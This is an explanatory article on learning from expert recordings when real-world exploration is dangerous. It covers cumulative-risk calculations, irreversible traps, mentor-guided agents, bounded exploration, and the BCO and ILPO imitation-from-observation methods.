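# Learning from expert recordings before real-world trials when exploration is dangerous

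## Learning by trial and learning by watching

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by acting, observing the result and adjusting what it does next. It suits games and simulators, where a failed attempt uses up only computing time. In driving, surgery, patient treatment and the control of industrial plants, a failed attempt can injure someone or wreck equipment. These fields often have large archives of experts doing the work well, so a system can instead learn as much as possible from the archives before taking a small number of real actions. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2019) proposed this approach for recordings, such as video, that show what happened but not the expert's actions that caused it.

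### Trial and error

Take a car that is learning to drive. At each moment it is in some *state*, which includes its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It picks an *action*, such as braking or steering two degrees to the left. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that the designers attach to what happens, perhaps a little for each metre of smooth progress and a large negative amount for a collision. Textbooks such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) call the learner the agent and everything it acts upon the environment. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

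E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. The sum covers many steps because a driving decision can have delayed effects. For example, a badly chosen gap in traffic may look fine for several seconds.

The car isn't given the rules by which its actions change its state. It has to learn them step by step, from records of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. It also can't just repeat whatever has looked best so far. Price and Boutilier (2011) point out in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* that early estimates are inaccurate, and an agent that always acts on them may never try the actions that the best policy requires. The car therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions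 whose results are uncertain to learn from them.

The most common method is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent acts at random with a small fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. In the example in *Learning to Play* (2026), ε is 0.1, so the agent takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random other action 10% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the random choice can also be the best-looking action. With two actions and the same ε, the agent then takes the worse-looking one 5% of the time.

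That 5% does not depend on how much worse the action looks. In a worked example, *Reinforcement Learning* gives the same figure when the two estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 as when they are 1 and 9. When choosing at random, the car would be as likely to swerve into oncoming traffic as to drift slightly within its lane. If it makes ten decisions a second, it will make about 60 random choices a minute at ε = 0.1.

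Boltzmann exploration can be less risky because it favours actions with higher estimated rewards. In the same example, it almost never picks the action rated 1 and picks the action rated 4.9 about 45% of the time. But this protects the car only if its estimates are already roughly right, and a car that has never swerved into oncoming traffic has little basis for estimating the reward of doing so.

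*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, observes that common exploration methods "make no attempt to avoid" dangerous situations. It adds that more systematic exploration could do more harm than random actions, because the agent would carry out a bad plan consistently. Random actions are sure to sample everything in the long run if every state can be reached from every other, a condition Price and Boutilier state explicitly. The condition fails when a car can be wrecked, because a wrecked car can't return to its earlier states.

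### Demonstrations with and without actions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* compares buying a tiger with buying a book about tigers as ways to learn about them. For the learning car, the equivalent of the book is a collection of *demonstrations*, or records of an expert doing the task.

Some demonstrations include the expert's actions. A test vehicle with a human driver can log the steering angle and pedal pressure alongside the camera images. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent for robots, in which a person moves the robot's arm by hand while the robot records its joint angles and the forces at the joints. Dashcam footage from the internet is a *state-only recording*, which shows successive situations but not the expert's actions.

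When the recordings include the expert's actions, the simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Training makes the recorded actions more probable under the policy by lowering the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in state s. Behaviour cloning needs no reward and no practice on the road. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) cites a 2016 system by Bojarski and colleagues that learned to turn raw images from one front-facing camera into steering commands, and then drove in traffic on local roads. Behaviour cloning is fragile, however, because one wrong prediction can bring the car into a situation that no recording covers.

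Behaviour cloning cannot start from dashcam footage, because the footage doesn't include the driver's actions, which the learner needs to predict. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* that requiring recorded actions would rule out most online video. One remedy is an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers which action led from one situation to the next. (A forward dynamics model predicts the next situation from the present one and an action.) If the lane markings slide to the right between two frames, the driver probably steered left. Once the inverse model has filled in the missing actions, behaviour cloning can proceed. But the inverse model has to learn from examples that include actions, and these usually come from the learner's own driving, so this often means the car still has to practise.

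It helps here to separate learning offline from learning by interaction. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three arrangements:

- In online learning, the current policy collects new data as it acts, and each update uses that data.
- In off-policy learning, the agent also reuses experience from its earlier policies, but it keeps adding more.
- In offline learning, the data set is fixed from the start, and the policy does not act until training is over.

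Levine and colleagues name driving and healthcare as fields where collecting data online is dangerous. They study offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded actions and rewards. Behaviour cloning is also offline but uses actions without rewards. Dashcam footage includes neither, so a system that learns from it offline can learn only from the order of the frames.

### Where the proposal came from

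Using an expert to reduce trial and error is a fairly old idea. Price and Boutilier studied implicit imitation, in which a learner watches how a mentor's situation changes, without knowing the mentor's actions, and uses this to decide which parts of the task to focus on. The learner still practises while learning from the mentor. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) reviews several methods that begin from a teacher's example runs, one of which reduced the time spent on random actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested training a baseline policy on a small set of demonstrations, then limiting how far further exploration could depart from it.

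In 2018, Torabi and colleagues added a distinction between practice before a demonstration and practice after it. They measured both in environment interactions, which they defined as time steps in which the agent must execute an action and observe the outcome to gather new data. Practice after the demonstration causes delay, and most methods need it again for every new task. It can also be dangerous. They wrote that a car that learns while operating on city streets "might endanger lives". They wanted the agent to practise first, "perhaps in a safer environment", and to use that practice for many tasks. The car would drive at random on an empty test track until it had learned what its wheel and pedals do. It would then watch recordings of city driving, infer the drivers' actions and copy them. They based this approach on human learners, who come to any new task with long experience of their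 own bodies.

A year later Edwards and colleagues objected to exploring before watching the expert. *Unguided exploration*, meaning exploration with no knowledge of which actions are dangerous, can be risky and costly in many real settings, even if it comes before the demonstration. Their system watches state-only recordings first and sorts the changes it sees into a small number of types. It gives each type a code, called a *latent action*, and learns which type the expert tends to produce in each situation. It then takes a few real steps to find out which of its own controls produces which type of change. They compared this to watching a friend play a video game before taking over the joystick. A person can learn the goal and the kinds of move by watching, but may still need a little time with the controls to find out what each one does.

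Which order is safer depends a good deal on whether there is a harmless place to practise. A test track is a reasonable place to learn what a steering wheel does, but it is much harder to think of an equivalent for learning how a patient responds to a drug. The order that Edwards and colleagues chose needs no practice ground, but the learner makes its first clumsy attempts at the controls during the real task.

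Their experiments do not settle whether this unguided exploration is safe, because all of them took place in simulation. The stage with real steps still used epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε = 0.2, and the data it gathered had to cover a diverse range of situations for the result to generalise. The method therefore reduces unguided exploration but does not eliminate it. In the harder level of CoinRun, a platform game used as one of the test tasks, the player could not recover from falling into a gap, which ended the attempt.

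Recent work still draws on this idea. *From Video to Control* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, discusses the 2019 method together with newer systems that infer actions from video. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) cites it among the early work on latent actions, and its own method combines recordings that lack actions with a small number of examples that include them.

### From the archive to the road

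Edwards and colleagues specified two stages, watching and then a little acting. Anyone who wanted to put such a car on a real street would have to surround those stages with others:

1. **Judge the danger.** Ask what the worst action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a simulator or a test track would make ordinary trial and error acceptable after all.
2. **Learn from recordings.** Train the policy offline, and recover the missing actions where the recordings lack them.
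3. **Look for faults.** Find the situations that the experts never met and the places where the policy has copied a coincidence. Careful drivers rarely skid, so their recordings contain little about getting out of a skid.
4. **Test without acting.** Try the policy on recordings it has not seen and in simulation, then run it in *shadow mode*, where it receives live inputs and logs its choices while a human stays in charge.
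5. **Run guarded trials.** Give the policy control for a limited number of steps, at low speed and in a restricted area, with someone ready to take over.

If developers find a fault during the third or fourth step, they go back to the recordings before the car has moved on its own.

### Interactions, exploration and harm

Claims about the safety of such methods are often based only on how many real-world steps a method needs, a number that is easy to confuse with two others.

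A *real interaction* is any step in which the policy's action takes effect in the world. Shadow mode involves none, because the human controls the car. An *exploratory interaction* is a real interaction in which the system tries something uncertain in order to learn from it. A *harmful event* is an injury, a collision or other damage. A car can drive for months without exploring, and every step its policy controls is still a real interaction. It can also crash without exploring if its policy is confident in a wrong action.

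The expected number of harmful events is the sum of each real interaction's chance of causing harm. If a car makes 100 exploratory steering movements in traffic, each with a 1% chance of causing a collision, the expected number of collisions is one. A million ordinary steps, each with a one-in-ten-million chance, would give 0.1, a tenth as many despite far more interactions. Making the same 100 steering movements on an empty test track would remove most of the danger.

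Torabi and colleagues describe a version of their method that needs no interactions after the demonstration but does need them beforehand. On the hardest of their simulated tasks, in which a four-legged figure learns to run, this version first took 500,000 steps, starting with a random policy. On cartpole, a simple task in which a moving cart balances a pole, it took 1,000. Edwards and colleagues matched the expert on cartpole in fewer than 100 steps, although they trained on 50,000 recorded expert states and the set-ups differ in other ways too.

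With ε = 0.2, about 20 of those 100 steps would involve a random draw, but the system explores on more steps than that. At the start it does not know which control produces which change, so even its best guess is an experiment. Neither group set out to count harmful events. The closest thing to one in cartpole is the pole falling over, which appears in the results only as a lower score.

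## Judging whether trial and error is too dangerous

Whether a system may learn by trial and error in the real world depends mostly on what happens when it gets something wrong. If a gripper drops a plastic cup, someone loses a few seconds. If a dosing system gives a patient far too much of a drug, no later dose may be able to repair the harm. Five questions separate cases like these:

- Can anyone undo the mistake?
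- How likely is harm on each exploratory step, and how many such steps will there be?
- Who bears the harm? It may fall on the machine, on its owner or on people who never agreed to take part.
- Can the developers reset the setting after a failure, or practise on a copy of it?
- Does a simulator exist that reproduces the dangers well enough?

A good answer to one of these questions is sometimes enough to make trial and error acceptable. For example, if technicians can restore a laboratory bench in a minute, it hardly matters that the robot on it fails most of the time.

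### How small risks add up

Suppose that every exploratory step has the same probability p of causing harm, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through n steps without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful event is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 in 10,000, the chance grows like this:

| Exploratory steps | Chance of at least one harmful event |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
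| 1,000 | 10% |
| 6,900 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

The learning car with ε = 0.1 would take about 60 random steps a minute, reaching 6,900 in just under two hours. To keep the total chance of harm below 1% over 10,000 random steps, p, the chance of harm on each one, would have to be about 1 in a million.

A short run of harmless trials is weak evidence that p, the chance of harm per step, is low enough. If p were 1 in 10,000, about 90% of 1,000-step trials would still pass without harm. Ruling out a p that high with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless steps.

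In practice, some steps are far riskier than others. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore give each step t its own probability μₜ of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₙ. The steps need not be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier ones into account. But people cannot observe μₜ, only whether a catastrophe happened and perhaps a few close calls.

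Independence fails most obviously when one fault affects many steps. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a car's policy has learned to misread wet roads. If it has, it causes harm on 1 step in 100; otherwise it causes none. The average risk per step is again 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one harmful event in 6,900 steps is now about 1% instead of 50%. The expected number of events is still about 0.7, because a faulty car that kept driving would cause about 69. A hundred cars with the same policy would all share the fault, so a harmless week with the whole fleet on dry roads is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

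The danger of an action can also depend on the actions before it. For example, a car may stay on the road after one random twitch of the steering wheel but end up in a ditch after five in the same direction.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An *irreversible state*, or trap, is one where no later action can undo the loss. An environment without traps is *ergodic*, meaning an agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

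Whether an environment counts as ergodic depends on what the designers include in the state. If the state describes only the car, hitting a cyclist looks reversible, because the car may be back on the road in a week.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning nevertheless starts from this assumption, for a good reason that Plaut and colleagues illustrate with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions. One brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent which is which. The agent can't rule out either action, because it could be the good one, but testing it could lock in low reward forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without some further assumption.

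Researchers usually assume that the agent can make up for any error later. Some assume that someone periodically returns the agent to its starting point, and others that every state can be reached from every other. A third option is to judge the agent only against what is still possible from its current state. By that standard, an agent stuck in a state where every action is equally bad is doing perfectly well. Plaut and colleagues argue that none of these approaches suits high-stakes uses, since a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

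*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how average reward per trip can hide the danger of permanent failure. In its example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where a passer-by destroys the robot on average once in 100 trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, so the direct route looks better if you compare single trips. But a robot that always takes it has an even chance of being destroyed within 69 trips, after which it earns nothing. Over 23 or more planned trips, the safe route has the higher expected total.

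This is easy to miss in simulation, where training usually consists of many separate attempts and the simulator resets with a new robot after each failure. If an attempt ends after one delivery, the training data include the 89 and the 80 but not the future deliveries lost when a robot is destroyed.

Losses can also accumulate without a single disaster. Baumann and colleagues discuss another example, in which an agent bets all its wealth on each of a series of coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss leave it with 90% of what it had (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), so almost every agent ends up near zero while a few very lucky ones pull up the average. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used learning algorithm, learned to play this game in a way that lost wealth over time.

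### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter asked what happens when an agent with a very strong performance guarantee, *strong asymptotic optimality*, meets an environment that contains traps. In any computable environment, such an agent will eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation it is in by then. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of what happens next, which covers nearly anything one might want to model.

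Their result needs one assumption about the real environment, which they call "No Heaven". They measure a policy's value as a weighted average of its future rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that no policy has a value approaching 1. In other words, no policy can earn near-maximal reward forever.

The theorem then states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if there is no recurring, recognisable situation in which some plan of fixed length would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. The event in the paper's title is the agent's own destruction.

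The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only three times, although the situation in which it could try again keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth try, which brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent never makes a fourth try. Its experience is therefore the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
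4. In the second environment it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays lower. It isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The agent must therefore try every plan over and over. If one of those plans has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero.

The last step uses the cumulative-risk formula again, with ε in place of p. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world with no means of destroying itself must have lost much of its ability to act. They also prove a slightly weaker version of the result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

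The theorem does not imply that every robot that explores will wreck itself. It concerns unlimited time and gives no rate, so it can't be used to estimate the risk to a car that explores for one afternoon. It also concerns agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and no company needs a delivery robot to be optimal in all of them. Ordinary exploration methods don't meet the theorem's premise either. Cohen and colleagues note that epsilon-greedy exploration with a shrinking ε can miss features of an environment that appear only at increasingly rare moments.

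For a system with a narrow job, making an event inaccessible may even be the aim. The theorem covers any event, including "the car hits a pedestrian". A fence around the test track makes that event inaccessible without incapacitating the car. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar point about chess programs, which lose nothing by being unable to destroy themselves.

The theorem does rule out an exploration method that is both safe and certain to find the best policy in every environment. Designers have to give something up, most obviously the certainty of finding the best policy. An agent that reasons carefully about probabilities may give up that certainty on its own. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent with one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks it equally likely that the date will never come.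 Testing the second action at the very start is worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed test at step 100, another test would lower the expected value to 0.46 at most, so the agent stops exploring for good and never learns whether stopping was a mistake.

A system that learns only from expert recordings incurs the same loss from the start. If no doctor in the recordings ever used the best treatment, the system cannot discover it.

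### Leaving the exploration to someone else

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for periods of various lengths. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

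With probability 1, Mentee's probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero, and the value of its policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The handover probability falls to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The mentor needs to be safe but doesn't need to be good at the task, and Mentee can end up doing better.

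Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The result is good, but the test was rather favourable because surgeons and drivers, unlike this mentor, don't have a perfect map of the dangers.

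The stated guarantee covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration, not the safety of the agent as a whole. If Mentee has generalised badly, it can still enter a trap while exploiting what it has inferred. The guarantee also requires the mentor's true policy to be among the candidates that Mentee considers. The full calculation over all computable environments is an idealisation that no computer can carry out.

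One of their arguments for a mentor also applies to recordings. They suggest that people may avoid very dangerous sequences of actions that they couldn't recognise as dangerous, simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A supervisor who only vetoes bad proposals could miss such a sequence, whereas an agent that follows what the mentor does will tend to avoid it. Kosoy had used a stricter form of the same idea in 2019, in an agent that takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. This works only when the number of states is finite, which is a problem for driving because a road never looks exactly the same twice.

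Plaut and colleagues removed that restriction. Their agent also has a mentor, and at any step it can ask what the mentor would do. They assume that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, becoming less reliable in proportion to the distance between them. If a doctor has given advice on a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same advice is probably sound for a 3.1 mm spot. Before taking an action, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help.

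They proved that the agent's average shortfall in reward against the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks a question both go to zero. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states. But the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, leaving out constant factors, the bound is about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 100,000 with two and more than 500,000 with ten, and a camera image has many thousands of dimensions.

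The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and its authors say it isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of offline data would remove the need to ask questions about every kind of situation. This is a theoretical argument for starting with recordings, although nobody has yet worked out how much they would improve the bound.

### Keeping exploration within bounds

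*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the tiger comparison to argue that a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which experiments are dangerous. It described the usual engineering practice in 2016, which was to write a rule for each known catastrophe. A learning helicopter, for instance, might have a fixed routine that takes over near the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For a system that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures could be too long to write down.

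They outlined several more general approaches. One is to change the objective, so that the agent optimises its worst-case performance or is penalised for variable results. Another is to limit the exploration. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or a backup policy has time to rescue it. If the designers have a trusted policy and a model of the environment, the quadcopter can also dive towards the ground, as long as the trusted policy could still pull it out of the dive. A third approach is to have people approve risky actions, but the agent may need to explore too often or too fast for them to keep up.

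The theory of bounded exploration has since become fairly well developed. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method that alternates between finding the largest zone in which the agent can stay within its safety limits, given the uncertainty in its model, and using data from that zone to reduce the uncertainty, which allows a larger zone. The process stops when neither the zone nor the model can be improved. In experiments on classic control problems, the agent never broke a safety limit. However, those problems are small, and methods of this kind depend on an accurate estimate of the model's uncertainty.

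The wider research is less reassuring about rare and serious harm. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) examined 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and found 178 risks. Of these, 148 mainly involved harm to the agent itself, as when a simulated robot falls into a hole. Only 10 mainly concerned other people or agents, and 20 concerned objects or surroundings. Sixty-seven had no real-world severity because the task was abstract, while 22 could have killed someone in a real version of the task.

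Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also estimated how often a risky action leads to the bad result. The result was certain for 112 risks, and they classed none as very rare (under 1%). They could not assign a frequency to another 35. These frequencies describe only actions that can go wrong, so they aren't the same as the p in the formula above. Still, researchers were mostly testing their methods on dangers that an agent would meet early and often. It is hard to know from such tests how a method would handle an action that is harmless 9,999 times and fatal once.

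### Where trial and error is the better choice

Exploration can still be reasonable where errors do little harm. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), a summary on a French robotics site, describes a system in which AI coding agents experiment directly on real robots. An agent writes a program for the robot, runs it, revises it based on the result and stores the working version as a skill to reuse. The system succeeded in 91.1% of attempts on average across eight real manipulation tasks. On a workbench with light objects and a slow arm, most failed attempts waste little more than time, and collecting an archive of expert recordings could easily take more resources than the failures would. Errors in software tasks can do even less harm, since developers can run the tasks in copied virtual machines and discard the copy after a mistake.

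Simulation is a stronger challenge to learning from recordings, because it can replace both the dangerous exploration and the demonstrations. *Cléo* (Feng et al., December 2026) presents an AI agent that develops robot policies with no human demonstrations of the task. The agent builds a simulated environment, generates data in it, trains a policy and repeats the process until the policy works on a real robot. The slow reasoning happens during development, and the robot runs a fast policy that can react in real time. The tasks include precise manipulation, quick reactions and the coordination of several arms. For work of this kind, developers can now train a policy in simulation instead of insisting on expert recordings or letting an untrained robot explore in the real world.

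Training in simulation doesn't remove the danger entirely, because errors in the simulator become errors in the policy. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, argues that a policy trained this way adapts to the assumptions of the simulation rather than to the friction, slack and sensor noise of a real machine, so tests on hardware remain necessary. The company Menlo transferred a walking policy from simulation to a real robot without further training. It put much of its effort into modelling the robot's motors and sensors accurately, and it claims success only on flat and mildly uneven ground.

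A simulator is adequate only if it models the dangerous part of the task accurately. For a robot arm, that part is mostly mechanics, which engineers understand well and can check against measurements. For a new combination of drugs, it is the patient's response, which no general law predicts closely enough. Developers would have to fit the simulator to earlier patients' records, so it would be least reliable for the doses that doctors had avoided.

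## Recovering the expert's missing actions

When no simulator is accurate enough, developers have to rely on recordings of experts. If the recordings contain only states, the system has to recover the expert's actions before it can imitate them.

Two early methods for recovering the missing actions combine practice and watching the expert, but in opposite orders. Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO), by Torabi and colleagues, starts with practice, while Imitating Latent Policies from Observation (ILPO), by Edwards and colleagues, starts with watching.

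### Practising before watching

BCO has four steps:

1. The system acts at random and records each situation s, the action a that it took and the situation s′ that followed.
2. It trains an inverse dynamics model p(a | s, s′) to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.
3. It applies this model to each pair of successive situations in the expert's recordings and takes the most probable action as the missing label.
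4. It trains a policy on the labelled recordings by behaviour cloning.

The inverse model needs only the part of the situation that describes the system's own body. In Reacher, one of the test tasks, a simulated arm has to touch a target whose position changes with each attempt. Torabi and colleagues trained the inverse model on the arm's movements without the target's position, so the same model could be used for other tasks with that arm.

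In an optional extension of BCO, the system runs its new policy briefly after cloning, uses the results to improve the inverse model, then labels and clones again. It repeats this until the policy stops improving. The table gives the number of real steps for each task. For the later rounds, it gives the range across different settings and numbers of demonstrations.

| Task | Random steps before the demonstration | Steps in the optional later rounds |
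|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 1,000 | No benefit |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car up a hill) | 2,000 | 6,300 to 122,200 |
| Reacher (touch a target with an arm) | 5,000 | 210,000 to 1.9 million |
| Ant (make a four-legged figure run) | 500,000 | 600,000 to 9.7 million |

Without the later rounds, BCO matched the expert on CartPole and did almost as well on Ant as GAIL, a leading imitation method that had access to the expert's actions. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many interactions to reach the same performance. On MountainCar, BCO did worse than the other methods tested. The later rounds improved the results, but in every setting in the table they took more steps than the random phase.

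Random actions rarely lead to the situations that experts reach. A car that jerks its controls at random on an empty track never settles at motorway speed, so an inverse model trained on its data has no examples of the tiny steering corrections that drivers make at that speed. A cloned policy gets closer to the experts' situations, so the data it collects are more relevant to the inverse model.

Robertson and Walter (2020) removed the random phase in *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, partly because a random policy is not always safe to run in a real environment. Their version, BCO*, starts by training a policy on a few demonstrations that include actions. It runs that policy for 25 attempts and uses the results to improve the inverse model. It then relabels the large state-only archive and repeats the process. In simulation it came close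 to the expert on MountainCar and Ant, and it matched ordinary behaviour cloning that had more than twice as many labels.

BCO* is safer only if the first policy is already fairly good. Robertson and Walter assume that the system can recover from its mistakes, and their analysis requires ε < 1/u, where ε is how often the first policy departs from the expert and u measures how much worse one wrong action can make the rest of the run. When the system can't recover from a mistake, u grows in proportion to the length of the run. On a drive of 10,000 decisions, the first policy could then depart from the expert at most about once. A policy trained on a few demonstrations is unlikely to be that good, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cases where exploration is most dangerous.

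### Watching before practising

ILPO begins with the state-only recordings and trains two networks on them. One is a forward model G. It takes a situation s and a latent action z, and predicts the change Δ = s′ − s. It makes a separate prediction for each latent action, and its loss penalises only the prediction closest to what actually happened:

L_min = min over z of ‖Δ − G(s, z)‖²

The other network is the *latent policy* π(z | s), which estimates how likely the expert is to produce each type of change in a given situation. Its loss compares the real change with the average of the predictions, weighted by these probabilities:

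L_exp = ‖Δ − Σ_z π(z | s) G(s, z)‖²

ILPO holds G's predictions fixed while training the latent policy on this loss. The full training loss is the sum of the two losses.

Suppose experts move along a line, stepping right 90% of the time and left 10%. The recordings contain changes in position of +1 and −1. A model that makes a single prediction would minimise its squared error by predicting the average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, a step no expert took.

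ILPO has two predictions here, one for each latent action. Suppose they start at 0.3 and −0.2. Every rightward step is closer to 0.3, so only that prediction moves, towards +1. Every leftward step is closer to −0.2, so that one moves towards −1. The model has now learned both types of change, but not which actions cause them.

The latent policy then has to match the average change of 0.8. If it chooses the +1 change with probability p, its average change is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = 0.9, which is how often the experts stepped right.

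The remaining step is *action alignment*, finding out which real control produces which change. The system has two unlabelled buttons, A and B. It presses A at position 4 and ends up at 3, a change of −1, so A moves it left. ILPO would need to press B too, because it has no built-in rule for concluding, as a person would, that B moves it right.

In the full method, each step of alignment goes like this:

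1. The latent policy picks the type of change that the expert would most probably produce.
2. A second network, the mapping, picks the real action that seems most likely to cause that change. With probability 0.2, the system takes a random action instead.
3. The system compares the situation that follows with each of the forward model's predictions. The closest one shows which latent action really occurred.
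4. It trains the mapping on that latent action and the real action it took.

A wrong choice in step 2 is still a useful training example, because step 3 records the change that happened, not the intended one. If the car was supposed to slow down and sped up instead, the system learns what the accelerator does, but the car has to speed up at the wrong moment for it to learn this.

The mapping also takes the current situation as an input, since a control's effect can depend on it. For example, Edwards and colleagues describe an upside-down agent, for which "move up" looks like "move down". Alignment takes more steps when the effects vary more.

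### Results and assumptions

As on CartPole, ILPO matched the expert within 100 real steps on Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing its tip upwards. On MountainCar and the two CoinRun levels, it performed worse than the expert but better than BCO. For CoinRun, it learned from images and had 1,000 recorded attempts. It often solved a level almost immediately, sometimes before taking any alignment steps, but with other random seeds, which set the networks' starting values, it never learned the task.

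Edwards and colleagues blame bad starting values for these failures. In the example of the line, this can happen if the two predictions start at 0.3 and −5. Both +1 and −1 are closer to 0.3 than to −5, so every recorded step adjusts the first prediction, which settles at 0.8. The second is never the closest, so it never moves. ILPO then has one useful latent action, which describes a step that doesn't exist. If this happened in a real car, the developers would want to know before alignment began. They could find out by checking how often each latent action's prediction is the closest to a recorded step.

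The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Discrete actions.** The system chooses from a short list, such as left, right and jump. Steering angles and drug doses vary continuously.
- **Deterministic transitions.** The same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Patients don't respond to a drug so predictably.
- **Varied demonstrations.** If the expert always does the same thing in a given situation, the recordings contain no alternatives for the model to tell apart. ILPO scored lower with demonstrations of this kind, although it still did fairly well.

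Edwards and colleagues expect most real recordings to be varied enough, because people make mistakes, react late and have different preferences. This is probably true of ordinary driving but less clear for surgery, where training is meant to remove this kind of variation.

Matching an average can also produce a bad latent policy. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, so their average sideways movement is zero. If the model has a third latent action for going straight, a latent policy that always chooses it matches the average perfectly, but the car drives into the obstacle. In *Learning to Act without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) make the related criticism that the average can be right even when the predictions for individual latent actions don't correspond to anything that happens in the environment.

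### Whether the reversed order is safer

The safety case for ILPO is that alignment needs few steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful event is about 1% over 100 steps and 10% over 1,000. Over 500,000 steps, harm is nearly certain, with about 50 harmful events expected.

But those budgets come from different tasks. The 500,000 steps are BCO's budget for Ant, which the original ILPO can't handle because Ant's actions are continuous. The fairer comparison is on CartPole, where ILPO used 100 steps and BCO used 1,000. ILPO also did better than BCO when Edwards and colleagues gave both methods the same number of steps, so it does save steps.

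Needing fewer steps is less of an advantage where there is a test track. If the track reduced the risk to 1 in a million per step, BCO's 1,000 random steps there would carry a total risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the risk of ILPO's 100 steps in traffic. ILPO could use the track too, but the steps it avoids would carry little risk there.

ILPO can make systematic mistakes in addition to those from its random draws and its untrained mapping's first guesses. If a few unlucky steps leave the mapping with the brake and the accelerator reversed, the car will speed up whenever the latent policy selects slowing down, which happens where the experts braked. The steps are then far from independent, and the error does the most damage in the most dangerous situations.

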